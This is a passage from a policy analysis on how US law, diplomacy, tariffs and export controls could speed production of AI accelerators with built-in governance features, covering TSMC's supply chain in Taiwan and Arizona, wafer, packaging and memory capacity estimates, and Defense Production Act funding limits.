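Most of the factory work on an advanced accelerator takes place outside the United States, where the Act's priority powers do not apply. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, DPAS applies to every company physically located in the United States, whoever owns it, and has no legal authority elsewhere. TSMC must therefore follow DPAS at its plants in Arizona but not at those in Taiwan. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies do not have to follow it either.

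An American supplier's factories may be outside the law's reach. Micron, for example, has its headquarters in Idaho but has made most of its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan and Japan. An agency could place a rated order with Micron in Idaho, but the plants in Taiwan and Japan would have no legal duty to prioritize it.

A foreign plant can still choose to honor a rating. The bureau calls this "a business decision" and warns that section 707, the Act's protection from claims, would not apply. Suppose TSMC's Arizona subsidiary accepts a rated order and asks its parent in Taiwan to package the chips ahead of other work. If a phone company's chips then arrive late, the company could sue the parent for damages, and the parent would not have section 707 as a defense. A contract clause excusing delays caused by government orders might not help either, because no government ordered the parent to package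 the rated chips first.

A foundry in Taiwan buys machines, spare parts and chemicals from US companies, but it can't put a rating on those orders without permission from the Commerce Department. Commerce can give that permission case by case if the purchase would promote US national defense. Washington could therefore offer TSMC's plants in Taiwan priority over other buyers for American parts, in return for a promise to put governance-equipped chips ahead of other work.

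### Where a rating stops along the supply chain

The table is based on a typical Nvidia accelerator. The substrate is the small, dense circuit board that connects the packaged chip to the rest of the server.

| Step | Main locations | Does a rating bind the supplier? | Where flow-down breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | California | Yes | At the designer's order to a foundry in Taiwan |
| Wafers | Taiwan, with some in Arizona | Only in Arizona | At the border, for anything the Taiwan plants make or buy |
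| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | No | At the order to SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron's foreign plants |
| Substrate | Japan, Taiwan | No | At the order to the substrate maker |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | No | When the wafers leave for Taiwan, even if they came from Arizona |
| Server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | Only in the United States | At any order for parts from abroad |

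A rating therefore binds companies at both ends of the supply chain but few in between. A server plant in Texas would have to assemble rated orders before unrated ones, but that would save little time if the accelerators were still waiting to be packaged in Taiwan.

TSMC also has a sales subsidiary, TSMC North America, in San Jose, California. Because it is in the United States, an agency or a chip designer could place a rated order for wafers with it. It would probably have to accept the order if it sells such wafers to other customers. But it owns no factory, and the bureau's guidance implies that its parent could ignore the rating. At most, the subsidiary could favor the rated order when it makes decisions such as how to divide a fixed supply among American customers. The rating would have no effect if TSMC makes those decisions in Taiwan.

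### Using a designer's place in the foundry queue

Placing orders with American chip designers is a more promising way for the government to influence production in Taiwan. Nvidia buys foundry capacity in advance and decides which of its products to make there. An agency could place a rated order with Nvidia in California, and Nvidia might then have to use its reserved capacity in Taiwan to fill it. TSMC would receive an ordinary commercial order from Nvidia.

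The legal basis is the DPAS scheduling rule, which requires a company to schedule its operations, "including the acquisition of all needed production items", in time to deliver each rated order. The rule doesn't exempt items from abroad. American defense contractors often need foreign parts, and a contractor that delayed buying them to serve a commercial customer first would have trouble arguing that it had given the rated order preference.

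How far this duty extends probably depends on how close the chips are to delivery:

- If Nvidia has suitable accelerators in an American warehouse, it clearly has to divert them when it can't otherwise meet the delivery date.
- If the accelerators are finished but still in Taiwan, Nvidia can usually decide who receives them. The duty should apply to that decision too, although a foreign subsidiary that owned the chips could claim to be outside DPAS.
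- If TSMC has not started the wafers, Nvidia may have to change the mix of products it orders. This is a reasonable reading of the scheduling rule, but the bureau's guidance does not address it.
- If Nvidia has no suitable slots left, it may have to ask TSMC for more. TSMC can refuse, or charge whatever Nvidia is willing to pay.

Much depends on how many wafer starts the designer has already booked. Suppose a foundry in Taiwan starts 10,000 leading-node wafers a week and an American designer has booked 4,000 of them. An agency places a rated order with the designer for accelerators that need 20,000 wafers in 30 weeks. As in the earlier example of a US plant, filling the order takes about 1,667 starts a week, or 42% of what the designer has booked.

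If the designer had booked only 1,000 starts a week, it would need 20 weeks to start the wafers, and the last ones would be ready in week 38, after 18 weeks of processing. If a rating bound the foundry, the missing starts could come from other customers' bookings. Under the indirect route they cannot, so the designer's own commercial buyers bear the whole delay while rival designers keep their production slots.

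A company with no foundry slots would gain nothing, which is a serious weakness if the company most willing to design a governance-equipped chip is a start-up. Commerce could try to make Nvidia give some of its slots to the start-up, but Nvidia's contract with TSMC might not allow a transfer. Nvidia might be able to order the start-up's wafers itself and resell them, but the government would then be asking it to buy wafers for a competitor, which goes much further than asking it to schedule its own products.

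### How a court might treat the indirect route

Nvidia's best legal argument would be that the government was using an American company to control a factory in Taiwan. Courts presume that federal laws apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Nvidia could add that Commerce tells companies they cannot use rated orders to buy from foreign suppliers.

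The government would argue that it was regulating a decision Nvidia made in California. In *WesternGeco v. ION Geophysical* (2018), the Supreme Court let a patent holder recover profits lost on foreign contracts because the conduct the law regulated, exporting components from the United States, took place domestically. The ruling concerned patent damages, but the government could use the same reasoning. Nvidia would still place an unrated order with TSMC, and TSMC would have no new legal duties.

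The government's argument is stronger for finished chips and future orders than for wafers already in production. Nvidia can change a delivery address or choose a different product for a production slot it controls, but changing wafers partway through production would need the foundry's cooperation and might be physically impossible. The supplier could also still refuse orders for items it does not supply. The indirect route could get the government more Blackwell accelerators with tracking software, but it would not make Nvidia design a licensing circuit.

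Section 707 should protect Nvidia if commercial customers in the United States sue over late deliveries. A foreign customer might sue in its own country, where a judge might not accept an American statute as a defense. Nvidia could reduce that risk by delaying American customers first, but then the delays from a US program would fall mainly on US buyers.

Over time, chip designers could also make the indirect route harder to use. If Nvidia expected frequent rated orders, it could have a foreign subsidiary sign its foundry contracts and decide which chips to make. The government might argue that executives in California still made the real decisions, but it would have to prove that. A program that offered designers acceptable prices and reasonable delivery dates would give them less reason to reorganize.

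### The reported plan to shift Nvidia's production

In November 2026, the Pentagon reportedly considered using the Act to pressure Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang as chief executive. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) relays the Washington Post's account that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others took part in the discussions. One unnamed official said the government could use the law to make Nvidia "shift more of its production" to military work.

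The Pentagon told Newsweek that these conversations "never happened". A Pentagon official said that none of Hegseth, Feinberg and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had made such a proposal. The Post relied on three anonymous sources, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. According to the Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*, it was unclear whether the idea ever reached the President. The article also cited a person familiar with the board's thinking, who said the board had not seen the talks as a threat.

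Nvidia has no factories, so its production is largely the capacity it has bought in Taiwan. The reported idea of using the Act to shift that production to military projects therefore assumed that the Act could reach TSMC indirectly, through a rating on Nvidia that changed what TSMC makes for it.

Even if that assumption is correct, the Pentagon would need real orders with real delivery dates. Buyers generally can't use ratings to get more than they need, so it could not fill Nvidia's schedule with unneeded chips to punish the board. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Post that the law does not support tying up Nvidia in government contracts. He thought export controls would be more effective.

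Greenwalt's objection would be weaker for a treaty program, because the agency would actually want the chips. The uncertainty about foreign capacity would be the same.

### Security of supply arrangements

The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, has a diplomatic substitute for ratings in some countries, called a security of supply arrangement. Under each arrangement, the Pentagon and a foreign defense ministry agree to help each other get priority from companies in their own countries. The Pentagon publishes a list of these arrangements.

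In the 2023 arrangement with Denmark, the United States offers help through DPAS, which can bind American suppliers. Denmark promises to set up a voluntary code of conduct under which Danish firms agree to make "every reasonable effort" to give American orders priority, according to Defense.info's *Working Allied Defense Supply Stockpiles* (2023).

If a foreign company has not joined its country's code, the Pentagon can ask that country's defense ministry to request that the company join or help with a particular order, but the company can decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021) says the arrangements are not legally binding. It warns that a company in a partner country could get preferred access to American suppliers and later fail to meet a US request. It suggests Congress could discourage this, for instance by suspending an arrangement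 after improper non-compliance.

Several countries that matter for accelerators had arrangements by March 2026, but Taiwan did not:

| Place | Main role in accelerators | Arrangement with the Pentagon | Published code of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Memory from SK Hynix and Samsung | Yes | No |
| Japan | Substrates, materials and some of Micron's memory | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | Yes | Yes, with a list of participating firms |
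| Taiwan | Wafers, packaging, substrates and servers | No | No |

Taiwan was also missing from Commerce's November 2024 list. The Pentagon's later list added India but not Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced processors.

The arrangements with South Korea and Japan could still help if memory or substrates were the bottleneck. The Pentagon could ask the South Korean government to encourage SK Hynix to put an order first. But SK Hynix would face the same risk of claims as any foreign company that honored a rating voluntarily, unless its contracts or South Korean law protected it. An executive who had promised the same memory to a large cloud company might help with a small military order but refuse one for hundreds of thousands of stacks.

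The arrangements also cover a narrower set of buyers than the Act does. The Department of War describes them as a way to request priority for its own contracts, subcontracts and orders. If Homeland Security ran the treaty program, as seems likely for commercial data centers, it might have to ask the Department of War to buy the chips on its behalf. A foreign defense ministry might reasonably question whether chips for civilian inspectors were a defense purchase.

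An arrangement with Taiwan would have to work around the fact that the United States does not formally recognize it as a country. There is a precedent in Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI and chip supply chains, in which Taiwan takes part as a non-signatory. According to BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security*, this brings Taiwan into the trusted group while avoiding the political and legal steps of formal accession. The two sides could probably agree on priority for chip orders in a similar way, but the promise would be no more binding than the one Denmark made.

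### What happened when Washington asked for car chips

The car-chip shortage of 2021 is the best recent test of what the United States can get from TSMC by asking. Carmakers cut chip orders when sales collapsed early in the pandemic. Demand then recovered faster than they expected, but makers of computers and other electronics had already taken much of the foundries' capacity. By January 2021, carmakers in several countries were stopping production lines because they couldn't get enough cheap chips.

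The United States, Germany and Japan asked Taiwan's government for help with the shortage of car chips. The US government wanted Taiwan to encourage its chipmakers to supply more to the car industry, and officials from the two governments discussed the shortage in early February. Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, had already met TSMC and other local manufacturers by then. On 28 January, TSMC announced that it was speeding car chips through its plants and reallocating wafer capacity to them.

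TSMC responded within weeks, without any legal order from Washington. In May 2021, it said it expected its output of microcontrollers, the small processors that control many parts of a car, to be 60% higher that year than in 2020. But Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the same month that her department was still pressing TSMC and Taiwan to put American carmakers first.

Relief took much longer to reach the car factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told the CBS program *60 Minutes* in May that the company expected to catch up with its customers' minimum needs by the end of June, about five months after its announcement. He added that car chips took seven to eight months to pass through the supply chain. In September, the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year because of the shortage, which continued to disrupt them in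 2022.

Not all of that delay was TSMC's fault. Other companies also made car chips, and a fire at a Renesas plant in Japan and a winter storm in Texas worsened the shortage. A binding rating would not have prevented the delay after TSMC acted, because the wafers still had to be processed, packaged and passed through several layers of suppliers.

The episode suggests a voluntary approach is reasonably promising for a small order of governance-equipped chips, but less so for a large one. Car chips brought in only about 3% of TSMC's revenue at the end of 2020, so the company could increase their output sharply without giving up much of its other business. But accelerators belong to a category that now brings in more than half of its revenue, so TSMC would have to disappoint its most valuable customers if a treaty program wanted a large share of the accelerator supply.

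There was also little disagreement about the goal in 2021. Carmakers wanted chips, and three friendly governments were asking for much the same thing. But American cloud companies might oppose a US request made on behalf of an AI treaty, and TSMC could cite their objections as a reason to wait.

In September 2021 the Commerce Department asked chip companies for data on inventories and orders, and Secretary Gina Raimondo said she might have to compel them to provide it if they didn't answer. TSMC responded by the November deadline but said it had not disclosed data about specific customers. A treaty agency could probably get general information about bottlenecks in Taiwan this way, but it would be harder to learn whose orders TSMC could move.

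### Tariffs as leverage

A government that cannot order TSMC to reschedule its work could instead threaten tariffs on TSMC's chips unless the company gave priority to those with built-in governance features. But American importers would pay the tariff, and buyers of advanced accelerators have no comparable foundry to switch to. Much of the cost would probably fall on the American companies whose chips TSMC makes, or on their customers.

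Tariffs have encouraged investment more effectively. Under a trade agreement that the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* dates to January 2026, Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American semiconductor and AI-related industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit. According to the Commerce Department's fact sheet on the deal, a company building chip plants in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the plants' planned capacity during construction without paying the chip tariffs. This gives TSMC a financial reason to build plants in Arizona, where a rating can bind it, but they take years to build.

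A more targeted tariff could influence which accelerators companies order. Suppose the government charged 25% on ordinary accelerators and nothing on governance-equipped ones. The tariff on a hypothetical $30,000 ordinary chip would be $7,500, so if the governance features added $1,000 to the price, American buyers would save $6,500 by choosing the chip that had them. Nvidia would then have a commercial reason to use its foundry slots for governance-equipped chips, and nobody would need to order TSMC to make them.

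The government has already treated some chips differently from others. In January 2026, President Trump imposed a tariff on only certain advanced chips under Section 232, a national security provision of trade law, and exempted several uses, including American data centers. The Supreme Court's decision against his emergency tariffs did not concern that provision. But the President would still have to connect a new tariff to a threat from imports, which is different from arguing that AI itself is dangerous.

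Until somebody sells chips with built-in licensing, a tariff would only make ordinary accelerators more expensive, because buyers would have no alternative to choose. The government could announce the tariff several years ahead to give designers time to respond. The tariff would also need to cover accelerators inside imported servers, or companies could avoid it by importing the whole machine. Even then, it would do nothing about chips that TSMC sells to buyers in other countries.

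### Export controls as leverage

Export controls reach further than the Defense Production Act because they can apply to foreign-made goods. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain items made abroad with American technology or equipment. TSMC relies on American machines, so the rule can cover chips that never enter the United States.

In May 2020 Commerce extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foundries made to Huawei's designs. TSMC then stopped taking new orders from Huawei, one of its largest customers, and ended shipments that September. A rated order could not have achieved this because DPAS does not cover TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

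But the power to block sales doesn't let Commerce decide which orders TSMC fills first. After TSMC lost Huawei's business, it could sell the freed capacity to any other buyer it chose. Commerce could restrict exports of ordinary accelerators to reduce competing demand, but it would still depend on Nvidia or another designer to order governance-equipped chips. If the queue were long, other buyers of ordinary accelerators might take the freed slots first.

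Commerce could combine an export restriction with a rated order. Suppose a new restriction cancels foreign sales that used 1,000 of Nvidia's weekly wafer starts in Taiwan. If an agency placed a rated order with Nvidia at about the same time, Nvidia could fill it from those starts without delaying its remaining customers. This would reduce the legal risk of the indirect route, because Nvidia would have less reason to challenge an order that replaced lost business. However, the restriction and the order would have to be closely timed, and the foreign buyers would lose the chips they had ordered.

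The United States could in theory make a stronger threat, to cut off TSMC's plants in Taiwan from American machines and spare parts. The threat would be hard to believe, because those plants make chips for Nvidia, Apple and AMD, and an interruption would delay the governance-equipped chips along with everything else. TSMC could reasonably expect Washington to back down before the damage became serious.

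### Taiwan's law and interests

Under Taiwanese law, TSMC's managers owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Taiwan's government owns only about 6% of the company, and foreign investors own most of the rest. The managers could justify a voluntary priority program if it preserved good relations with Washington or brought in profitable business. They would find it harder to justify breaking contracts with major customers at the request of a foreign government that offered no protection from the resulting claims.

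Taiwan also limits how much of TSMC's technology can leave the island. In late 2025, Taiwanese officials described a rule that would keep the company's overseas plants two generations behind its most advanced process at home. If Taiwan enforces such a rule, persuading TSMC would not be enough to move its newest production to Arizona, where a rating could reach it. A chip with governance features would be easier to cover with a rating if it could be made on an older process.

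Taiwan's caution is partly military. The "silicon shield" is the idea that other countries will help defend Taiwan because they depend on its chips. The Stimson Center thinks Taiwan's dominance in advanced processors, together with deeper ties between American and Taiwanese companies, could strengthen that shield. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open* describes Washington's opposite concern about depending on a single foreign source for chips vital to the economy and national security. It also describes the risk that the push to bring production to the United States could hollow out Taiwan's industry.

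Taiwan also depends on the United States for weapons and political support against China, which claims the island as its territory. When the two sides signed a trade pact in February 2026, Taiwan's president was trying to pass a $40 billion special military budget under pressure from Washington, according to Semafor's *US-Taiwan ties get dose of stability as defense tensions linger* (2026). Taipei would be reluctant to reject a serious American request outright, especially if the Pentagon made it.

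Asking Taiwan to supply chips for an AI treaty would be more awkward than asking for missile or car chips. The treaty might reduce world demand for AI accelerators, TSMC's most valuable business. China would probably be a party and might object to any formal role for Taiwan. Taiwan's government could worry that the United States and China were deciding the future of its main industry without it. It would have more reason to cooperate if the program guaranteed purchases over several years and gave Taiwanese officials a say in how it worked.

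A voluntary contract with TSMC, supported by Taiwan's government, would probably be the most practical arrangement. An agency or an American designer could pay in advance for a fixed number of wafer and packaging slots, and TSMC could schedule its other customers around them. Signing the contract two years ahead, while engineers were still designing the chip, would avoid most of the conflict that a late rated order would cause. If the chip were late, the contract could let TSMC sell the slots to other customers and refund part of the price.

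## What plants in the United States could make

In early December 2026, factories in the United States could make processor dies for advanced accelerators, but no American plant was packaging accelerators with TSMC's CoWoS process or making high-bandwidth memory in volume. A priority rating could get wafers through TSMC's Arizona plant sooner, but the dies would then go to Taiwan for packaging, and the rating can't move them up the queue there.

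### Working lines

| Plant | What it makes | Wafers a month | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first plant | 4-nanometre processors | about 20,000 | Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Broadcom, Qualcomm |
| Intel Fab 52, Arizona | 18A processors | about 40,000 when fully ramped | mainly Intel itself |
| Intel, New Mexico | Intel's own types of advanced packaging | not published | mainly Intel itself |

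The nanometre figures are names for generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The list of TSMC's customers comes from WPXI's *Trump heads to Arizona to highlight jobs tied to AI boom*.

The figure of 20,000 wafers a month is an estimate. TSMC says only that its Arizona campus will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. Industrial Info's *TSMC's Phoenix Fab 21 Expansion Strengthens US Semiconductor Manufacturing* puts the first plant's output at 10,000 to 30,000. TrendForce cites reports that Intel's Fab 52 will start about 40,000 wafers a month, roughly twice as many as TSMC's first plant, which implies about 20,000 for TSMC.

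A priority rating would be useful at TSMC's Arizona plant because the plant has a queue of orders. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) reported in March 2026 that customers had booked all the output of four TSMC plants in Arizona, three of which had not opened.

The plant's technology limits which accelerators a rating could speed up. Nvidia's Blackwell generation uses a 4-nanometre process, and in July 2026 the plant produced some of the first American dies for the GB300, a Blackwell accelerator, according to *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026). The newer Vera Rubin generation uses a 3-nanometre process, which the plant doesn't run.

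Intel mostly makes its own PC and server processors at Fab 52, but it also offers the plant's process to outside customers. Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, reports that Intel agreed to give the government a 10% stake and that Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and collaborate with it on AI chips. Given these ties, Intel might willingly make a chip with governance features, but it would need a design made for its process.

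### Announced lines

| Plant | What it will make | Main customers | Planned output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2-nanometre processors | Tesla | start planned for 2026 |
| Micron, Idaho | memory wafers | accelerator and server makers | first wafers in mid-2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, second plant | 3-nanometre processors | TSMC's existing US customers | third quarter of 2027 |
| Amkor, Arizona | advanced packaging | Apple, Nvidia | early 2028 |
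| SK Hynix, Indiana | high-bandwidth memory stacks | accelerator makers, chiefly Nvidia | second half of 2028 |
| TSMC Arizona, packaging | CoWoS and related processes | TSMC's existing US customers | before 2029 |
| TSMC Arizona, third plant | 2-nanometre processors | TSMC's existing US customers | perhaps by early 2029 |

Few owners have published monthly volumes for these lines. The dates are company targets, some from 2025, and chip plants often open late.

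TSMC's second Arizona plant is the closest to adding capacity for newer accelerators. Chief executive C.C. Wei said in October that workers had finished the building and were installing equipment (call transcript in 张 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC plans to start moving equipment into the third plant in September 2027 and is preparing the site for a fourth (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* (Tom's Hardware) gives a long-run goal of at least 100,000 wafers a month for the Arizona site, but no date.

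Taiwan will remain far ahead of the United States for some time. *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) estimates that TSMC will be able to start about 90,000 wafers a month on its 2-nanometre process alone by the end of 2026. More than 90% of the company's capacity is in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*. Jacobs writes that even if current projects raise US chip capacity by about half by 2030, the country will have only about 10% of world output.

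### Wafers for one million accelerators

Suppose a treaty program requires one million governance-equipped accelerators in a year, about 5% of the 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips. Each accelerator has two 800-square-millimetre processor dies, about the size of those in a Blackwell.

A standard formula estimates how many dies fit on a round wafer, where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of one die:

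dies per wafer ≈ π*d*² / 4*A* − π*d* / √(2*A*)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer, the formula gives 88.4 minus 23.6, which rounds down to 64 whole dies.

If 60% of the dies work, each wafer yields an average of 38.4 good ones. The program needs two million, which would take about 52,000 wafers, or 4,300 a month. That is about 22% of the first Arizona plant's estimated capacity. The share would be 43% if the plant can make only 10,000 wafers a month and 14% if it can make 30,000.

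Yield matters nearly as much. Foundries rarely disclose it, and designers can raise it by disabling the faulty sections of a die and selling it with the remaining sections active.

| Share of dies that work | Good dies per wafer | Wafers a month | Share of a 20,000-wafer plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25.6 | about 6,500 | 33% |
| 60% | 38.4 | about 4,300 | 22% |
| 80% | 51.2 | about 3,300 | 16% |

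Plants in the United States could therefore meet the demand for processor wafers, even on pessimistic assumptions. If a 20,000-wafer plant made nothing else, it could produce dies for about 4.6 million accelerators a year at 60% yield. A program for one million would take a little over a fifth of that annual capacity, which is a large share to take from the plant's other customers but leaves them the rest.

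This calculation assumes a chip designed for the plant's 4-nanometre process. Existing Blackwell dies meet that condition, but a chip with a licensing circuit would need a finished design first.

### Packaging and memory for the same chips

CoWoS joins the processor dies and memory on an interposer, a thin layer that carries the wiring between them. The two dies in the example cover 1,600 square millimetres. Eight memory stacks of 110 square millimetres each add 880, and the gaps and edges might bring the total to 2,800.

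TSMC builds these packages on round carriers the size of a wafer. The formula for dies gives roughly 12 packages per carrier, although it is less accurate for pieces this large. One million accelerators would need about 83,000 carriers, or 6,900 a month over a year, even if every package worked. TSMC had no CoWoS capacity in the United States in December 2026.

Memory takes many more wafers than the processors do. If each accelerator has eight memory stacks and each stack contains 12 memory dies, one million accelerators need 96 million memory dies. At 110 square millimetres per die, a wafer holds about 579. If 60% of the dies survive manufacturing and stacking, the program needs about 276,000 memory wafers, or 23,000 a month. The estimate excludes the separate control die at the bottom of each stack.

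| Step | Needed each month | Working US capacity | Next US capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 4,300 | about 20,000 at TSMC | 3-nanometre wafers in the third quarter of 2027 |
| CoWoS carriers | 6,900 | none | Amkor in early 2028 |
| High-bandwidth memory wafers | 23,000 | none in volume | Micron from mid-2027 at the earliest |

Packaging most limits what a priority rating on an Arizona wafer can achieve. Without a suitable packaging plant in the United States, the processor dies have to leave the country. The United States also lacks high-bandwidth memory, but companies can ship finished memory stacks to wherever the packaging takes place.

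Packaging capacity is also short worldwide. TSMC said in October that its CoWoS packaging capacity still couldn't fully meet demand, although it adds more every year, according to 吳 (2026), in *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展*. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) calls such packaging one of the biggest constraints on accelerator production. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC's finance chief promised to work with customers toward the goal of providing enough CoWoS capacity.

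Memory could later become the tighter constraint. SK Hynix's Indiana plant will stack and package memory dies, but the company plans to make those dies in South Korea. A rating could put an order first in Indiana without getting the dies there any sooner. Micron's Idaho plant will make memory wafers under US jurisdiction, but Micron will also need somewhere to stack the dies. It has said it intends to bring that work to the United States too.

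### The trip to Taiwan

In Reuters' *TSMC plans to open chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029* (2026), Nellis and Cherney quote TSMC executive Kevin Zhang on the company's plan to add CoWoS packaging in Arizona. They report that Apple and Nvidia already buy chips from TSMC's Arizona plant, but that many of those chips must go to Taiwan for packaging. Saleem's account of the GB300 dies shows that Nvidia's accelerators were still being sent there in July.

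The flight takes little time, and the delay comes from the packaging queue at the destination. If the wait for packaging is longer than the wait for wafers, finishing the wafers two months early may only leave the dies in storage for two extra months.

Storing dies could have some value, because they can be packaged later, while factory time that goes unused is lost. An agency could collect dies from Arizona during 2027 and have Amkor package them in 2028. But buyers can't use ratings to get goods before they need them, so the agency would have to explain why it needed dies in 2027 that nobody could package until the next year. It would also be paying for chips that a newer generation might overtake while they were in storage.

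The missing packaging plants matter most for chips that exist today. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to design a licensing circuit, so a design begun in January 2027 would be finished between mid-2028 and early 2031. If Amkor and TSMC keep to their schedules, at least one of them will have a packaging plant working in Arizona by then. A rating could then cover the chip's production from wafer to finished package, but not the production of memory dies or substrates in Asia.

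Using Intel for packaging might save time. Intel opened its New Mexico packaging plant in January 2024 and offers packaging for dies from other foundries. Its EMIB technology connects processor dies to high-bandwidth memory through small silicon bridges. An agency could therefore plan from the start for a chip whose wafers are made in Arizona and packaged by Intel, which would leave memory and substrates as the main imports.

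An existing Nvidia die would probably need changes to fit this plan. Its designers arranged its connections for TSMC's package, and Intel would have to develop and test a new package. Wei also said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and that he didn't think anyone else could. He has an interest in saying so, and the package in the example is smaller, at a little over three times that area. But Intel or Amkor would have to get more than the size right.

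### Why a design cannot simply move to another foundry

If TSMC's Arizona plant is full, the order can't easily be moved to Intel or Samsung, because engineers arrange a chip's transistors and wires according to one foundry's rules. These rules specify such things as how close together two wires can run and how quickly each kind of transistor switches.

To move a chip to another foundry, engineers first replace the small circuit blocks from the old foundry's library, the memory cells, and the circuits that communicate with other chips. They then lay out the chip again and check that every signal still arrives on time. The new foundry makes photomasks and runs test wafers. If the wafers show a fault, the engineers may have to repeat part of the work.

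TSMC's 4-nanometre process and Intel's 18A differ especially widely. According to TrendForce, 18A transistors have a gate that wraps around the channel that carries current, and the power wiring runs along the back of the wafer. TSMC's process uses an older transistor shape and brings in power from the front. These differences affect the whole layout, so moving an accelerator between the two would require redoing much of its physical design, which would probably take more than a year.

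Tesla's AI5 chip shows that a company can use two foundries if it plans for them. Elon Musk said in 2025 that TSMC and Samsung would make slightly different versions of the chip because each company turns a design into silicon in its own way. Tesla had to pay for both versions. A treaty program could also use two foundries to make a governance-equipped chip, so that a delay at one would not stop the program.

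Moving a chip between two TSMC plants that run the same process is much easier than moving it to another company's process. The design rules are the same, so Nvidia could have GB300 dies made in Arizona without redesigning the chip. TSMC still has to check that the new plant's wafers match the old plant's. The government's quickest way to get more of an existing chip made where a priority rating can apply is therefore to have its designer order more of it from TSMC Arizona.

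Because designs are hard to move, a threat to take business elsewhere is also weaker. An agency couldn't credibly threaten to move a finished design from TSMC to Intel within a month. It would have more bargaining power before choosing a foundry, when the engineers could still design for either company.

### Title III money for new capacity

The government pays for most Title III loans, purchases and subsidies from the Defense Production Act Fund, which the Secretary of Defense manages. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law caps the fund's annual unobligated balance, the money not yet committed to projects, at $750 million. H.R. 7688 would raise the cap to $2 billion.

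Even a full $750 million is small next to the cost of a chip plant. It would cover about 11% of Amkor's Arizona packaging campus, which the company put at $7 billion when it broke ground in October 2025. It would cover only 2% to 3% of a 2-nanometre wafer plant, which TechSpot says costs $25 billion to $35 billion. It would cover a larger share of smaller packaging projects, such as SK Hynix's Indiana plant, announced at $3.87 billion, or Intel's New Mexico packaging investment, which Intel put at $3.5 billion.

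The cap does not limit how much Congress can give the fund. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the Act since the 2020 fiscal year, of which $10 billion was for the pandemic. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027, including $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. Even half of that would in principle easily cover a packaging plant, but chips would have to compete with weapons for the money.

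Large awards also face a spending threshold. For loans and loan guarantees, the President must notify the responsible committees in Congress before the total passes $50 million. Above that amount, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies for one industrial shortfall need an act of Congress. H.R. 7688 would raise the threshold to $100 million and require only that Congress be notified when awards exceed it.

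The President can waive these limits in some circumstances. On 20 April 2026, President Trump issued five determinations to support coal, oil, natural gas, the electricity grid and large energy infrastructure. According to Mondaq, each waived the requirements in section 303(a)(1) to (6) of the Act, including written findings for each award and notice to Congress. Trump relied on a provision for shortfalls that would severely impair national defense.

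A president could issue a similar determination for chip packaging in a day. It would require the usual finding that industry couldn't meet the need in time. Opponents would point out that Amkor and TSMC were already building the plants with mostly private money, and that TSMC had pledged $265 billion to Arizona. The President could answer that their plants would open too late. The April determinations included the same finding about energy companies, many of which also invest heavily without federal help.

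The April determinations supplied no new money. According to Mondaq's article, the Energy Department will probably draw on its existing loan programs and on funds from an earlier infrastructure law. The government's semiconductor grant program, which awarded TSMC $6.6 billion under President Biden, is an existing source of money for packaging. But a determination is easy to reverse, so a company planning a plant for the next 20 years might not rely on one.

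### Choosing between a loan and a purchase commitment

A loan uses less of the budget than a grant of the same size, because Congress normally has to appropriate only the expected loss. If officials expected to lose 10% of a $2 billion loan, it would use $200 million of the budget. But Amkor and TSMC can probably borrow privately while demand for accelerators is this strong, so a low-interest government loan might raise their profits without getting a plant built any sooner.

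A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a plant's output at an agreed price if nobody else does. It helps when a company knows how to build something but doubts that it can sell it. Suppose packaging costs $600 per accelerator and the government commits to buy one million packages. The government would pay at most $600 million, and nothing if commercial customers bought all the output.

Demand for ordinary accelerator packaging already exceeds supply, so a government commitment to buy it would change little in the near term. The commitment might do more to persuade a company to build capacity for the years after 2028. Wei acknowledged in July that adding up TSMC's customers' forecasts would exaggerate real demand, according to TechSpot. A cautious packaging company will therefore build less than its customers ask for, and a government commitment could cover part of the risk of building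 more.

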